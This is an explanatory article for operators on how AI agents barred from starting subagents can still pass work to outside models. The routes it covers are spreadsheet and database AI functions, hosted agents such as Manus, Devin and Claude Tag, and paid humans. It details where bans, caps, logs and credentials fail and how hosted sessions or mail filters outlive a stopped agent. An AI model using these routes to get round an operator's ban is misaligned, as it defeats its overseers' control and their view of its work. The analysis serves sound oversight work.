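# Indirect delegation to AI through third-party services and humans

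## What a ban on delegation covers and what it leaves open

In indirect delegation, an AI agent gets finished work from a model that someone else runs, through a service or a person, without starting a model itself. When the people in charge of an agent forbid it to start other agents, they enforce the ban through a handful of settings in the agent's own software. Those settings don't stop an agent with an email account, a spreadsheet or a little money from sending part of its work somewhere a model will do it.

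### Agents, tool calls and subagents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a shell (a command line that can start other programs). The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its limits.

An ordinary program, called the scaffold, connects the model to the world. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that seven of them rely mainly on one simple loop. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, then the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model names the action in a tool call, a short structured message with the name of a tool and the values to use, such as "send email" with an address and a body. Tool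 calls are the model's only way to act, so a request to send email has no effect if the scaffold offers no email tool. The agents in Rombaut's sample offered their models between 0 and 37 tools, and an operator's control over an agent begins with the list of tools it offers.

Agents now often have a tool for starting a subagent, a second model process that does part of their task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the parent writes a message describing the job, and the subagent begins with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at once), its own instructions and its own set of tools. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it does not see the parent's conversation and returns only a summary. The exception is a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. OpenAI's Responses API, through which developers call its models, provides six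 actions for delegating to subagents: create a subagent, queue a message for it, give it more work, wait for it, interrupt it, and list the tree of agents.

"Direct spawning" covers every way in which an agent starts a subagent itself, whether through a built-in tool, a command or a call to a model provider's API. It is attractive because it keeps bulky intermediate material out of the parent's context, lets independent jobs run in parallel, and allows a cheaper model to handle the simple ones.

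### Why operators limit subagents

The most immediate reason is money. Each subagent does its own model work, so a run with subagents uses more tokens, the units of text in which providers bill, than a comparable run with a single agent. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an earlier guide to the company's coding agent Codex, warns that if subagents can start their own subagents, a broad instruction can lead to repeated fan-out, with more cost and delay at each layer. The defaults in *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the documentation for another agent program, OpenClaw, allow five active children per agent session and nesting to depth five, so a full tree would hold 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents. Some other limit, such as the operator's credit, would probably stop it first. But Soldani (2026) writes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that Claude Code can delegate to as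 many as a thousand copies of itself in one run.

Delegation also makes oversight harder. An agent's transcript records its messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, written reasoning. An operator who reads only the parent's transcript sees a request and a summary, while the work itself is recorded elsewhere. In OpenAI's Agents API, a service for running agent sessions, a live stream reports when subagents start and what the agents do to coordinate, but it can omit the content of their messages and doesn't provide a full transcript. The operator has to look up each subagent's saved history, which the operator has a right to see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the wider difficulty using "span of control", a term from the study of organisations for the number of workers a manager can direct effectively. Nobody has settled how many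 agents one expert can oversee before fatigue and errors set in.

Subagents tend to inherit their parent agent's permissions. According to OpenAI, a subagent in the Agents API inherits the parent's connections to outside tools and the credentials for them. Codex applies the parent's current sandbox and approval choices to each subagent, even if the subagent's own definition file sets different defaults. A sandbox is a limit, enforced by the operating system, on which files and networks a program can reach. Similarly, if a user has switched off permission prompts for the main conversation in Claude Code, they are off for its subagents too. An operator can still give a subagent a shorter list of tools, but a permission carelessly granted to a parent can easily pass to twenty subagents.

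The last reason is responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold that delegation not only divides a task but also transfers authority and, with it, responsibility for the outcome. They describe a chain in which agent A instructs B and B instructs C, and each carries out any request that does not break a hard rule. A slight misreading by A can then pass through B unexamined and cause harm at C, and it is hard to tell afterwards which agent should have caught it. They propose that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to check them. A ban on subagents is a cruder remedy that limits the chain to one link.

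### What the ban acts on

The strictest ban removes the agent's delegation tool. In Claude Code, an operator can deny the Agent tool in the permission settings, or run the agent from an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or actions it may use, and leave Agent off it. OpenAI's Codex has a single switch for its multi-agent tools, which is on by default. In the Agents API, delegation is off unless the developer turns it on for the session.

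A written instruction is much weaker. OpenAI offers developers a sample message for the Responses API that tells the model not to spawn subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them. The tool is still available, so the restriction depends entirely on the model's compliance. Soldani calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control, and considers confusing the two the most persistent mistake in current practice.

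Operators who want some delegation cap its depth and number instead. The documented defaults vary a good deal:

| Software | Layers below the main agent | Subagents at once | Total in a run | Documented by |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 | No limit | Anthropic |
| Codex, earlier guide | 1 | 6 | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Codex, newer guide | No setting listed | Adjustable; Codex picks the default | Not stated | OpenAI |
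| Agents API | Not stated | 6 | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Responses API | No fixed limit | 3 | No fixed limit | OpenAI |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children and 8 concurrent runs per session | Not stated | OpenClaw |

These limits restrict delegation less than they seem to. With a cap of three subagents at once but no cap on the total, a long run can still use any number of them. In Claude Code, a resumed subagent counts toward the limit of 20, but the limit isn't checked when it resumes, and the limit doesn't apply in ultracode, a setting for heavy work. A depth limit is not a ban on delegation either, since a depth of one in Claude Code stops subagents from starting their own subagents but still allows the first layer.

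Operators can also control delegation through credentials. An agent needs a key or a login to call a model provider directly, and removing the delegation tool doesn't remove a key stored on the same machine. According to Soldani, a hook in Claude Code (an action that runs automatically at a set event) can query a model or start a subagent, and a mod (extension code that runs inside Claude Code itself) can call a model on the user's plan or key. An operator who wants no second model involved has to check extensions like these as well as the tool list.

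A serious ban on delegation also covers shell commands, because a shell can start any program on the machine, including other agents. Claude Code has deny rules for particular shell commands, which apply to both the main conversation and its subagents. Sandboxes also limit what commands can reach. In documentation from early 2026, OpenAI describes a default sandbox for local Codex that keeps network access off, but a separate setting governs web search, so an agent "without network access" may still send queries to the web. In Claude Code, the permission rules and the sandbox govern the model's tool calls but not code that a plugin runs by itself.

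The tool list, caps, credentials and process rules all govern what happens on the operator's own machine and account. Under these controls, an email that asks a stranger for a summary is the same as any other email. If the agent is allowed to send email, a ban on subagents gives no grounds for blocking this one.

### Three questions that define indirect delegation

Much ordinary software now contains an AI model, so a definition of delegation that counted every contact with a model would be useless. Three questions narrow the definition.

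The party that runs a model is the one that starts it for the job, writes its standing instructions and can stop it. Ownership of the hardware is little help in identifying that party, because most of these models sit on a large company's servers. When an agent starts a subagent or calls a provider with a key, all of this happens on the operator's side. When a help-desk product drafts a reply, the vendor has made those choices and the customer sees the draft.

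Model providers bill and log model use by account. A subagent's use goes on the operator's account, where the operator's spending caps apply. Use of a model inside a spreadsheet product normally goes on the vendor's account, even though the operator may pay the vendor a subscription.

Cases differ in who chose to send the work. The agent may have picked out part of its task and sent it off to get a result back, or someone else may have set things up so that a model processed the material without any decision by the agent.

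An agent delegates indirectly when three conditions hold: someone other than the agent and its operator runs the model, the usage counts against that party's account, and the agent chose to send the work. Using a subagent doesn't meet the first two conditions. The third distinguishes delegation from mere contact with a model, and it is the one that causes problems in practice.

Some search engines show an answer above their links, written by a model that the search company runs and pays for. If an agent looks up a firm's postal address and gets a paragraph of model prose with it, this is not delegation, because the agent asked for a fact and sent no work anywhere. Typing in a page of customer letters and asking for the main themes is delegation, because it is a task-shaped request, an outgoing message that sets out a piece of work and asks for the finished result. The same search engine can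 receive both queries, so applying the ban requires looking at the query rather than sorting search engines into permitted and forbidden ones.

A spam filter is an easier case. The mail provider runs it on every incoming message, whatever the agent is doing, so the agent neither chose the filter nor requested its sorting decisions.

Using a translation button counts as indirect delegation. Suppose the agent has to report on a letter in Portuguese and presses the button. The vendor runs the model and pays for it, but the agent chose to send the letter and uses the result in its work. Few operators would object. Tomašev and colleagues would probably leave the case out, since they reserve the word "delegation" for tasks above some basic level of complexity, though they add that simpler outsourcing still requires care. It is hard to say where that threshold lies, and a button that translates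 a letter may sit beside one that summarises it in the same menu. It seems better to count both as indirect delegation, without implying that the agent did anything wrong, and let the operator decide which to allow.

The colleague who uses a chatbot is the hardest of the four cases. The agent asks a member of staff to condense a report, and she pastes it into a chatbot on her own account. The agent certainly delegated to a person, which Tomašev and colleagues treat as a standard case of delegation, but she chose to use the model. The route still meets the definition in its effects, because someone else ran the model on another account and its output ended up in the agent's task. Whether the agent chose to have a model do the work depends on what it asked for and what it had reason to expect, and it may never learn how she did the job. If her employer is also the operator and pays for the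 chatbot, the answer to the account question changes too, and the case moves closer to ordinary office work.

### An example: 400 complaints

A hypothetical retailer gives an agent 400 customer complaints to summarize and forbids it to start subagents. The retailer has removed the delegation tool, supplied no key for a model provider and allowed no shell. The agent still has email, a shared spreadsheet, web search and a small budget.

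The job is easy to split because each complaint is independent of the others. OpenAI's earlier Codex guide describes an experimental tool for this kind of work, which reads a table and starts one subagent per row. Here it would start 400 subagents, running six at a time under the default cap. Without them, the agent can still do the work by reading the complaints in batches and keeping notes. That will take longer, and the agent may lose details from the early batches, so outside help would be convenient but not necessary.

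A route is a way for a task to leave the agent and an answer to come back. Four routes remain open, and none of them needs the delegation tool, a provider key or a new process on the retailer's machines.

- The spreadsheet may contain an embedded AI feature, a model-powered function inside software sold for another purpose, and the agent could use it to fill a column with a summary of each complaint.
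- The agent could email the file to a hosted agent product, an agent on a vendor's machines that accepts whole tasks by email, chat, ticket or web form.
- If one of its tools supports an agent-to-agent protocol, a published standard by which one agent finds another, sends it a task and collects the result, it could pass the complaints to a remote agent that offers summaries.
- It could spend the budget on a freelance worker, who might read all 400 complaints or might paste them into a chatbot.

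## AI features inside ordinary software

The retailer's agent can most readily reach an outside model through the shared spreadsheet. Google Sheets has a function, written `=AI()` or `=Gemini()`, that takes an instruction and optionally a range of cells, and puts a model's answer in the cell containing the function. One of Google's examples asks for a one-sentence summary of a customer's feedback, which is almost the same as the agent's task.

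Many other products have similar features. They differ in who pays for the model, how much work they accept and whether an administrator can switch them off. Some are closer to direct spawning than to indirect delegation.

### One call, step by step

Suppose the complaints are in column B, and the agent writes `=AI("Summarise this complaint in one sentence", B2)` in cell C2. The operator's two main records of what follows are the agent's transcript and the activity log that Google keeps for a company's account administrators.

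| What happens | Agent's transcript | Administrator's records |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The agent writes the formula | The whole formula, inside a tool call | No AI event yet |
| The agent selects the cell and clicks "Generate and Insert" | A click | An event with the account, time, application and type of action |
| Google's server builds the prompt | Nothing | Nothing further |
| A model runs on Google's account | Nothing | Nothing further |
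| The answer appears in the cell | Plain text, once the agent reads the sheet | An edit in the version history under the account's name |

An agent may be unable to use the function unless it can click a button. Google's instructions describe selecting cells and pressing the button, and they mention no way for a program to trigger the model. An agent that works in a browser can click as a person would, but one that only writes values through a programming interface may end up with a column of formulas that never run.

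The operator can't see how the server builds the prompt. A vendor normally adds its own standing instructions, and Google's help page doesn't reproduce them. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, which documents a similar function in Excel, does explain how the user's part of the prompt is assembled. The user alternates pieces of instruction with cell ranges, and the server joins them into one prompt for a model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

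Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* lists one named action for the Sheets function and another for batches, and states that the log goes back up to 180 days. The fields listed in Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* include the user's email address, the application, the action, and network and device details, but not the text of the prompt or answer, though Google notes that the list is incomplete. An administrator can therefore see when the agent's account used the function, but needs the transcript or the sheet to see what it asked for.

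It is also unclear how well the log separates people from programs. In a Google forum thread, *Which action fields should be excluded when measuring human actions*, one contributor counts the Sheets event as a human action but wants to exclude it if it can also occur in an automated loop. An operator can avoid most of this confusion by giving the agent its own login. If the agent uses an employee's login, its actions and the employee's appear under the same name.

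### The 400 complaints in a spreadsheet

The agent puts a summary formula beside each of the 400 complaints. Google generates at most 350 selected cells at a time, so the agent clicks once for 350 cells and again for the other 50. One more formula can then summarize the whole column of short summaries, for a total of 401 calls. If the column is too much text for one cell, the agent can condense it in eight groups of 50 and combine the eight results, for a total of 409 calls.

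According to Google's *About AI usage limits*, the standard business and enterprise plans allow each user 5,000 generated cells a month, and an add-on raises this to 25,000. The cheapest business plan doesn't include the function. The job would use about 8% of the smaller allowance, plus one cell for each summary the agent regenerates. Because Google sets an allowance rather than charging per cell, the work would add nothing to the retailer's bill. If an operator allows only six subagents at once, that cap doesn't limit how many cells Google fills in parallel.

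Excel users had a slower version of this route until recently. Microsoft limited its function to 100 calculations every ten minutes, so 400 separate formulas would have taken at least half an hour, although a single formula could take a range of cells and return several results. The function didn't run in workbooks labelled Confidential or Highly Confidential, so companies could block it for sensitive data without blocking it everywhere.

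Microsoft withdrew Excel's COPILOT function on September 14, 2026, before it left preview. Its notice to administrators, *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026), directs users to the Copilot side pane, a chat panel beside the sheet that can still summarise text, classify data and look things up on the web. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) objects that a chat answer is no replacement, because a formula stays in the workbook, recalculates and is visible to anyone who opens the file. An operator also loses evidence, because a chat request leaves no formula in the sheet to show what the agent asked for.

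### Switches in office, mail and chat software

Google holds the model credential for all these office features, and the agent uses an ordinary login. On some plans, including Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus, administrators can turn Gemini, Google's family of models, on or off separately for Gmail, Calendar, Meet and Chat, and for a group that includes Drive, Docs and Sheets. It is on by default. Business Standard lacks this control, even though its users get the AI function. Its administrators can instead turn off the broader "smart features" setting, which Gemini needs to work in these applications. Filtering network destinations helps little, because the AI function belongs to the same service as the spreadsheet.

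Turning Gemini off in one application does not stop it from accessing that application's data. Google gives the example of a Gmail user who asks Gemini about a Drive file while Gemini is off for Drive. If the retailer turned Gemini off for the group that includes Sheets but left it on for Gmail, the agent could still ask Gemini about the complaints file from its mailbox.

Automations have their own controls. Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building automated flows, has a separate entry in the same panel, and Google also lets administrators block only certain AI steps. AppSheet, its tool for building business applications without code, has its own switch. Google's *Limits and limitations with AI in automations* puts AppSheet's limit at about 30 queries a minute, so 400 complaints would take around 14 minutes. An administrator who wants to stop programmatic use has to check each of these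 settings separately.

In chat, mail and help-desk software, AI features usually take the conversation already on the screen as their input. Google's activity log has separate actions for suggesting replies and for summarising a thread, a direct message or a whole chat space. A help desk's summary button similarly summarises a ticket. The vendor writes the instruction behind such a button, so an agent that presses it may be unable to control what the summary covers.

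Many of these features also run without the user asking, which makes them contact with a model rather than delegation. Google's log labels events "inactive" when Google doesn't consider the user to be actively engaging with Gemini. An operator looking for delegated work can exclude those events and read the rest.

### Model calls inside a database query

Companies often keep complaints in a database instead of a spreadsheet, and some database products let a query call a model. *AI_COMPLETE (Single string)* documents a function that does this in the data platform Snowflake. The query names a model and gives it a free-form prompt, and if the prompt refers to a column, the function produces a response for every row. A single query on 400 rows would therefore make 400 model calls, while the agent's transcript would record one tool call. Each response can run to 4,096 tokens by default, or about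 16,000 characters at the usual four characters per token.

The current list in Snowflake's *AI_COMPLETE (Prompt object)* includes frontier models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Snowflake provides access to them, so the agent needs only a database login. Any login works by default because, according to Snowflake's *Privileges and model access for Cortex AI Functions*, the necessary privilege and database role are both granted to PUBLIC, a role that every user has automatically. An operator who creates a login for the agent to read a single table has probably also given the agent access to a frontier model.

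An administrator can revoke this access for everyone and grant it back to particular roles, or grant single functions. The privilege covers programmatic use, since every call is a query. Permission for a single function makes no difference while the general permission is still in place. Revoking only the database role leaves access to two functions that aggregate and summarise text across rows. The privilege does not affect queries inside native applications, which are programs that run within Snowflake.

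Snowflake charges for this work by the token, using AI credits that cost $2.00 each, or $2.20 if the customer restricts where requests may go. The number of credits per million tokens depends on the model. SELECT, which sells cost-management software for Snowflake, calculated using older models and rates that 20,000 reviews would cost about $7 with a mid-sized Llama model and about $72 with Claude 4 Opus. At those rates, 400 reviews would cost between 15 cents and $1.44, and 400 complaints four times as long would cost less than $6.

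Snowflake's *Monitor and control Cortex AI Functions spending (General availability)* (2026) describes a usage record that breaks consumption down by user, role, model and query. A company can use it to set a monthly limit for each user and automatically revoke access when someone exceeds it. If an agent isn't supposed to make model calls, any entry under its name is a warning sign.

BigQuery, Google Cloud's data warehouse, has a similar function. Google Cloud's *The AI.GENERATE function* includes an example that sorts consumer complaints into billing disputes, service issues and reporting errors. But the credentials work differently. Google Cloud's *Set permissions for generative AI functions* explains that a query normally runs with the user's own credentials, and that an administrator must first grant that user a role for calling models. Project owners already have this permission. Withholding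 the role blocks the function no matter how the query is submitted, so the default is safer than Snowflake's.

BigQuery bills its model calls to the operator's own cloud account, so under the definition of indirect delegation they are direct calls to a model provider, written as database queries. Snowflake is a mixed case because it arranges access to the models but the customer pays for every token. An operator who has banned direct spawning should treat the ban as covering both.

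Quotas won't enforce it. The default allowance is 40 billion input tokens per user per day, according to Google Cloud's *Control costs with token quotas*. If a complaint with its instruction comes to about 350 tokens, the retailer's job needs 140,000, and the agent could run it more than 285,000 times a day. An administrator can set a lower quota, but Google counts usage in millions of tokens, a unit larger than the whole job, and warns that limits below a few million may be inaccurate.

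### Answers from search engines

When a search engine shows an answer written by a model, the search company holds the credential for the model, and the person searching may not need an account. Google launched AI Overviews, its summaries above the search results, in the United States in May 2024. It gave users no setting to turn them off, but it did offer a "Web" filter that shows only links.

For an agent, the choice of search tool matters more than such settings. An agent that operates a browser gets the same page a person would, including the summary. An agent that searches through a programming interface may get a list of links or a finished answer, depending on the interface. The operator can choose a tool that returns only links.

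A search box is poorly suited to processing 400 complaints, though conversational versions such as Google's AI Mode accept longer requests and follow-up questions. Search is more useful as part of other embedded features. The Sheets function can draw on Google Search, and a BigQuery query can give its model Google Search as a tool. An operator who has withheld web search from an agent should check for these features, because the agent may still receive web information through a spreadsheet cell.

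### Models in browsers, operating systems and cloud platforms

Chrome can run Gemini Nano, a small model that works on the user's own computer and that web pages can call through Google's Prompt API. Google's *The Prompt API* lists the requirements as a desktop computer with at least 22 GB of free storage, and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores. Apidog, a company that makes software for API developers, says the model can take about 4,000 tokens of input and produce about 1,000 of output, with no tools and no charge per call. About a dozen complaints would fit in one prompt. Apple and Microsoft also build small models into their operating systems.

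A call to Gemini Nano does not meet the first two criteria for indirect delegation, because no outside party runs the model and the use doesn't count against anyone's account. It is more like a subagent without tools that runs on the operator's own hardware, but removing the delegation tool and every provider key does not disable it. The call also doesn't appear in network logs, because the prompt stays on the computer.

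In 2026, Windows Central reported that users were angry that Chrome had downloaded the model, a file of about 4 GB, without asking. Administrators can prevent the download with a policy described in STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025). Setting the policy to 0, or leaving it unset, lets Chrome download the model automatically, while setting it to 1 stops the download. The programming interface cannot run without a model on the machine, so blocking the download also prevents programmatic use.

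The same policy does not control Gemini in Chrome, a separate assistant in the browser. Administrators must enable two settings for it, one for the Gemini app and one for the browser, and can block it by turning off either (Google, *Gemini in Chrome*).

Cloud platforms offer larger models to any program that runs on them. Developers on Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications, can build agents that call models from its Workers AI service. Cloudflare's *Using AI Models* describes these models as built in, with no API key required. The project's configuration file needs a short entry called a binding, and a separate gateway can manage rate limits. The operator's hosting account is in effect the credential, so this too is closer to direct spawning. Searching the agent's machine for provider keys would miss this access, so it is more useful to check who may edit the configuration file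 and deploy code.

### From single functions to assistants

The single functions are quite weak helpers. The Sheets function can use only its instruction, the cells in its range and web results, not the rest of the spreadsheet or other files in Drive. It returns only text, and Google doesn't support placing it inside another formula. The Excel function ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and Microsoft advised against using it for calculations or for work with legal consequences. Snowflake notes that its older completion function keeps nothing between calls, so a caller who wants a conversation has to send the full history each time and pay for those tokens again.

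Summarising complaints one at a time works within these limits, but finding out why complaints about one courier doubled in March does not, because it requires opening order records, following up leads and keeping track of failed explanations. An agent that relies on single functions has to do all this itself and can hand over only the small, repeated judgements.

Vendors have since removed many of these limits. Snowflake's current function accepts up to five documents in one prompt with Claude models and up to 20 with Gemini models, and some models also take audio and video. Snowflake also sells agents that run multi-step workflows, and charges for each service they use. In Google Sheets, an assistant can build and edit whole spreadsheets and work through multi-step analyses. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* describes Gemini drafting a report with citations,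 using only company material that the user already has permission to view. Administrators choose which services Gemini may draw on.

It is therefore no longer safe to assume that embedded AI has a fixed button, takes only short inputs, or lacks tools. The remaining limit is mostly on how much people can use it. Google allows each user 100 prompts a month for building and editing spreadsheets, or 500 with the add-on, compared with 5,000 cells for the simple function.

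A 100-prompt limit is loose for an agent with one large job. The retailer's agent could use one prompt to ask the Sheets assistant for the main themes in all 400 complaints. It might get a less careful reading than it would from 400 separate calls, but it would do much less of the work itself, and the administrator's log could contain only one event. Such an assistant differs little from a hosted agent product, except that it is inside a spreadsheet.

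## Hosted agents that take work by email, chat or web form

A hosted agent product takes over much more of a job than a spreadsheet function does. The retailer's agent could attach all 400 complaints to one email, ask for a report on the main themes and wait for the reply. An agent on the vendor's machines would plan the work, choose its tools and decide when it had finished. These products generally work only for people who have an account or share a workspace with someone who does, so knowing the email address usually isn't enough.

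### From a request to a result

Anthropic describes each stage for Claude Tag, a public beta product that lets a company's staff give work to the model Claude in Slack, a team-chat program.

1. Someone writes "@Claude" in a channel, followed by a request.
2. If the task needs tools or investigation, Claude Tag starts a session in a thread under the message and builds a sandbox for it, in this case a temporary computer in the cloud.
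3. The model works through the task. It can read the channel's history, search the workspace, run code and use any outside systems that an administrator has connected. It updates a checklist in the thread as it goes.
4. It posts the result in the thread as an answer, a document, a chart or a pull request, which is a proposed code change for someone to review.
5. A few minutes later Anthropic releases the sandbox but keeps the session's transcript. If someone replies in the thread, the session continues in a fresh sandbox.

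In Anthropic's example, an employee asks Claude at 9:02 what is still open before a product launch. Claude reads 14 threads and checks them against the launch plan. At 9:06 a colleague asks it to add vendor quotes, and Claude delivers the finished list at 9:08. An agent could make the same request in a single message, then move on to other work.

### Coding agents in issue trackers and team chat

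Programmers keep bugs and requests in issue trackers, and they can assign an issue to a coding agent. On GitHub, Microsoft's service for hosting code, a user picks Copilot as the assignee, much as they would pick a colleague. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot then adds an eyes emoji to the issue, creates a branch (a separate line of changes to the code), opens a draft pull request and starts work in a temporary environment. When it finishes, it asks the user for a review. The assignment can come from the website, the mobile app, a command line or a programming interface, so a program can also make it.

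According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, each task can cover only one repository (the store of files for one project) and produce at most one pull request, and a session stops after 59 minutes. Users can start tasks from Slack or Microsoft Teams, or set up automations that run on a schedule or whenever someone opens an issue. Every paid Copilot plan includes the agent, but on company plans an administrator has to turn it on first. GitHub lists the Pro plan at $10 a month, and since June 2026 that price has included $10 of usage plus a variable extra amount.

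Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, accepts work from more places. Cognition lists Slack and Teams messages, Jira and Linear tickets, GitHub and GitLab events, schedules, and webhooks, which are web addresses that let another program start a session. Devin has a free plan with limited use. According to Cognition, the team plan costs at least $80 a month, and a full seat on it costs $40. Mistral AI has a similar coding agent that starts from a Slack thread and works in a cloud sandbox.

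The retailer might still be able to use these products, even though its complaints aren't code. Cognition's *Slack* includes a command that starts a Devin session for database queries, data analysis and charts.

### A general agent with an email address

Manus sells a general-purpose agent that takes tasks by email. The company resumed independent operations under its founders in September 2026, after Meta's planned purchase fell through, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

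Each user gets a personal Manus email address and can write to it, forward a message to it or copy it on an email thread. Manus accepts common attachment types, including spreadsheets and PDFs, and emails status updates and the result. A simple summary takes one or two minutes, while thorough research may take 10 to 15. Each task uses credits from the user's account.

This would suit the retailer's agent well. Its transcript would show one outgoing email with a spreadsheet attached and, perhaps 15 minutes later, a reply. Manus advises users with a long list to ask for its Wide Research feature, for example to analyse all 50 items, instead of making a "single-threaded request". It also advises against emailing highly sensitive information, which customer complaints may well contain.

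For repeated work, a user can create a workflow address with saved instructions. In one of Manus's examples, the agent judges the tone of each customer feedback message, extracts the main issues and posts a summary to a Slack channel. Once the user sets a mailbox filter to forward matching messages, each one starts a task without anyone asking. Manus allows three workflow addresses on a free account and 30 on a paid one.

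### Research tasks typed into a web page

Copilot also takes research requests through a panel on GitHub's website. The user types a question or a goal, and Copilot studies the repository and can write a plan before it changes any code. A user who starts from Copilot's chat page can ask about progress during the session, which carries over the earlier conversation. By default the research covers only the chosen repository, although the repository's owner can connect other data sources. Copilot's research would help the retailer only if the complaints were in a GitHub repository.

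An agent that operates a browser and has a login can fill in a hosted agent's web form as easily as it can write an email. The request appears in its transcript as typed text and a click, so a reviewer who looks only at outgoing messages would miss it.

| Product | Lowest-cost access | Task length | Repeated work |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Copilot cloud agent | Paid plan, from $10 a month | 59 minutes at most | On a schedule or after an event |
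| Devin | Free plan with limited use | Until it finishes or reaches a spending limit | On a schedule, after an event or at another program's request |
| Manus by email | Free account with credits | About 1 to 15 minutes | Whenever mail reaches a workflow address |
| Claude Tag | Team or Enterprise plan, billed by usage | Up to hours or days | On a schedule or after an event |

### How hosted agents differ from embedded features

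Unlike the Sheets function, a hosted agent can open files, run code and follow up on what it finds, so the first agent could hand over the whole question of why complaints about one courier doubled. The hosted agent may also have wider access than the first agent. Claude Tag uses accounts that an administrator set up for a Slack channel, and everyone in the channel gets that access, regardless of their own permissions. If the administrator has connected the order database, the first agent could get an answer from records it has no permission to open.

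Hosted agents can also work for longer, though the documented times vary widely. Anthropic's *Claude Tag*, published when the product launched in June 2026, describes an agent that can schedule tasks for itself and pursue a project "over hours or days". Copilot's limit is under an hour, and Manus usually needs only minutes. A capable agent could probably do a job like the complaints in a few minutes, so a short time limit gives the operator little protection.

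A hosted agent may start its own subagents. Cognition's *Devin can now Schedule Devins* (2026) describes a weekly test in which Devin starts another Devin for each page of an application, runs them in parallel and combines their findings into one report. Each Devin has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the vendor's cloud. The retailer's ban or cap on subagents doesn't apply to the ones Devin starts.

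If the retailer already has Claude Tag, the work in its channels counts against its own usage balance, under a spending limit it sets, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*. This arrangement doesn't meet the account condition for indirect delegation, which makes it another mixed case, like Snowflake.

### Work that continues after the first agent stops

Stopping an agent ends the process on the operator's side but doesn't notify the vendor, so a hosted session continues and delivers its result to a mailbox or thread that the agent no longer reads. Someone has to cancel the session separately. Manus users can reply "Cancel" to a status email or stop the task in the app, and Claude Tag shows a Stop button in the channel thread while it works.

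Scheduled work is harder to clean up than a forgotten one-off task, which usually does limited harm because it ends by itself. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved Claude Code tasks that run in Anthropic's cloud and keep working when the user's laptop is closed. Claude Tag also has routines. According to Anthropic's *Set up routines*, they continue if their creator leaves the organisation but stop if the creator is removed from the channel. Anyone in the channel can ask for a list of its routines and disable them.

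Removing Claude from the channel stops it from responding there but doesn't delete anything. According to Anthropic, the routines stay on record and return if someone adds Claude back. To delete them, an administrator has to remove the channel's settings entry or disconnect the workspace.

Devin can set up its own schedules on request and keeps notes from one run to the next. By default, a new automation can run up to 50 times an hour with no per-session spending limit. A busy trigger could start 1,200 sessions in a day, as long as the account had credit. Administrators can block external triggers, such as Slack messages, but this control doesn't cover schedules.

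With Manus, part of the setup is a forwarding filter in the operator's own mail system. If an agent created the filter, it keeps sending complaints to a workflow address after that agent is shut down. An operator who shuts down an agent should check for mail filters as well as for schedules and automations on any vendor account the agent could use.

### What the operator and the vendor can see

If the retailer has no account with the vendor, it sees only the message its agent sent and the reply. The hosted agent's plan, tool calls, intermediate files and subagents appear in the vendor's records and perhaps the account holder's. The reply may describe how the hosted agent did the work, but the retailer can't check that description.

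An account holder can see more, and how much depends on the product. GitHub records Copilot's changes as commits (saved steps in the code's history) and provides session logs. Cognition can give a Devin session its own Slack channel, with a live log of the thoughts and tool calls behind each message.

Claude Tag gives administrators a less complete record. People in a channel can read its threads, and administrators can see spending by channel and a page that lists scheduled work, memory files and network events. An Anthropic support article describes an audit view that also lists one-time tasks. But administrators have no page or export that shows the individual messages people send to Claude. Anthropic keeps the full transcript of each session, including messages since deleted from Slack.

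The hosted agent's actions can also be hard to trace in other systems. Claude Tag uses its own accounts in a channel, so when it queries a database for the retailer's agent, the database log would normally record Claude's account as the user. If the retailer searched the log for its own agent's login, it would find nothing and would have to match the query times to the Slack thread.

### What vendors check about the sender

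Manus accepts tasks only from addresses that the account holder has approved, up to ten. The retailer's agent therefore can't use the service just by finding a Manus address. Unless someone at the retailer has already approved the agent's mailbox, the agent has to open an account. The check identifies only the mailbox, so if the agent shares one with an employee who uses Manus, the vendor can't tell their requests apart.

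Slack users must each link a Devin account before they can use Devin from Slack. A program that calls a webhook must include a secret, which is a long password, with each request. Automations have looser checks, because a message in a watched channel can start one, but whoever sets up the trigger can filter by whether the sender is a human or a bot. By default, GitHub automations respond only to private repositories. Cognition warns that anyone on the internet can comment on a public repository, which raises the risk of prompt injection, where hidden or misleading text gets a model to follow a stranger's instructions.

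Claude Tag is more open by default. Anyone in a channel where it is active can give it work, without a Claude account. An owner can require people to sign in, but that setting covers only messages people send themselves, so Claude can still reply to an app or bot that mentions it. An operator who wants to keep an agent away from Claude Tag should therefore turn Claude off in the agent's channels.

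Requiring payment is a weak check on its own. Copilot's cloud agent requires a paid plan, and a company has to fund its Claude Tag balance, but Devin and Manus offer free accounts. The retailer's agent could buy a month of Copilot Pro even on a small budget.

Vendors also apply their usage policies after the customer has signed up. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows the company to monitor use and suspend an account without notice. It also forbids customers from processing personal data without consent, which could matter for 400 complaints containing names and addresses. But a policy like this would not normally cover whether the customer's own employer has forbidden the request.

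### Whether another agent can be the customer

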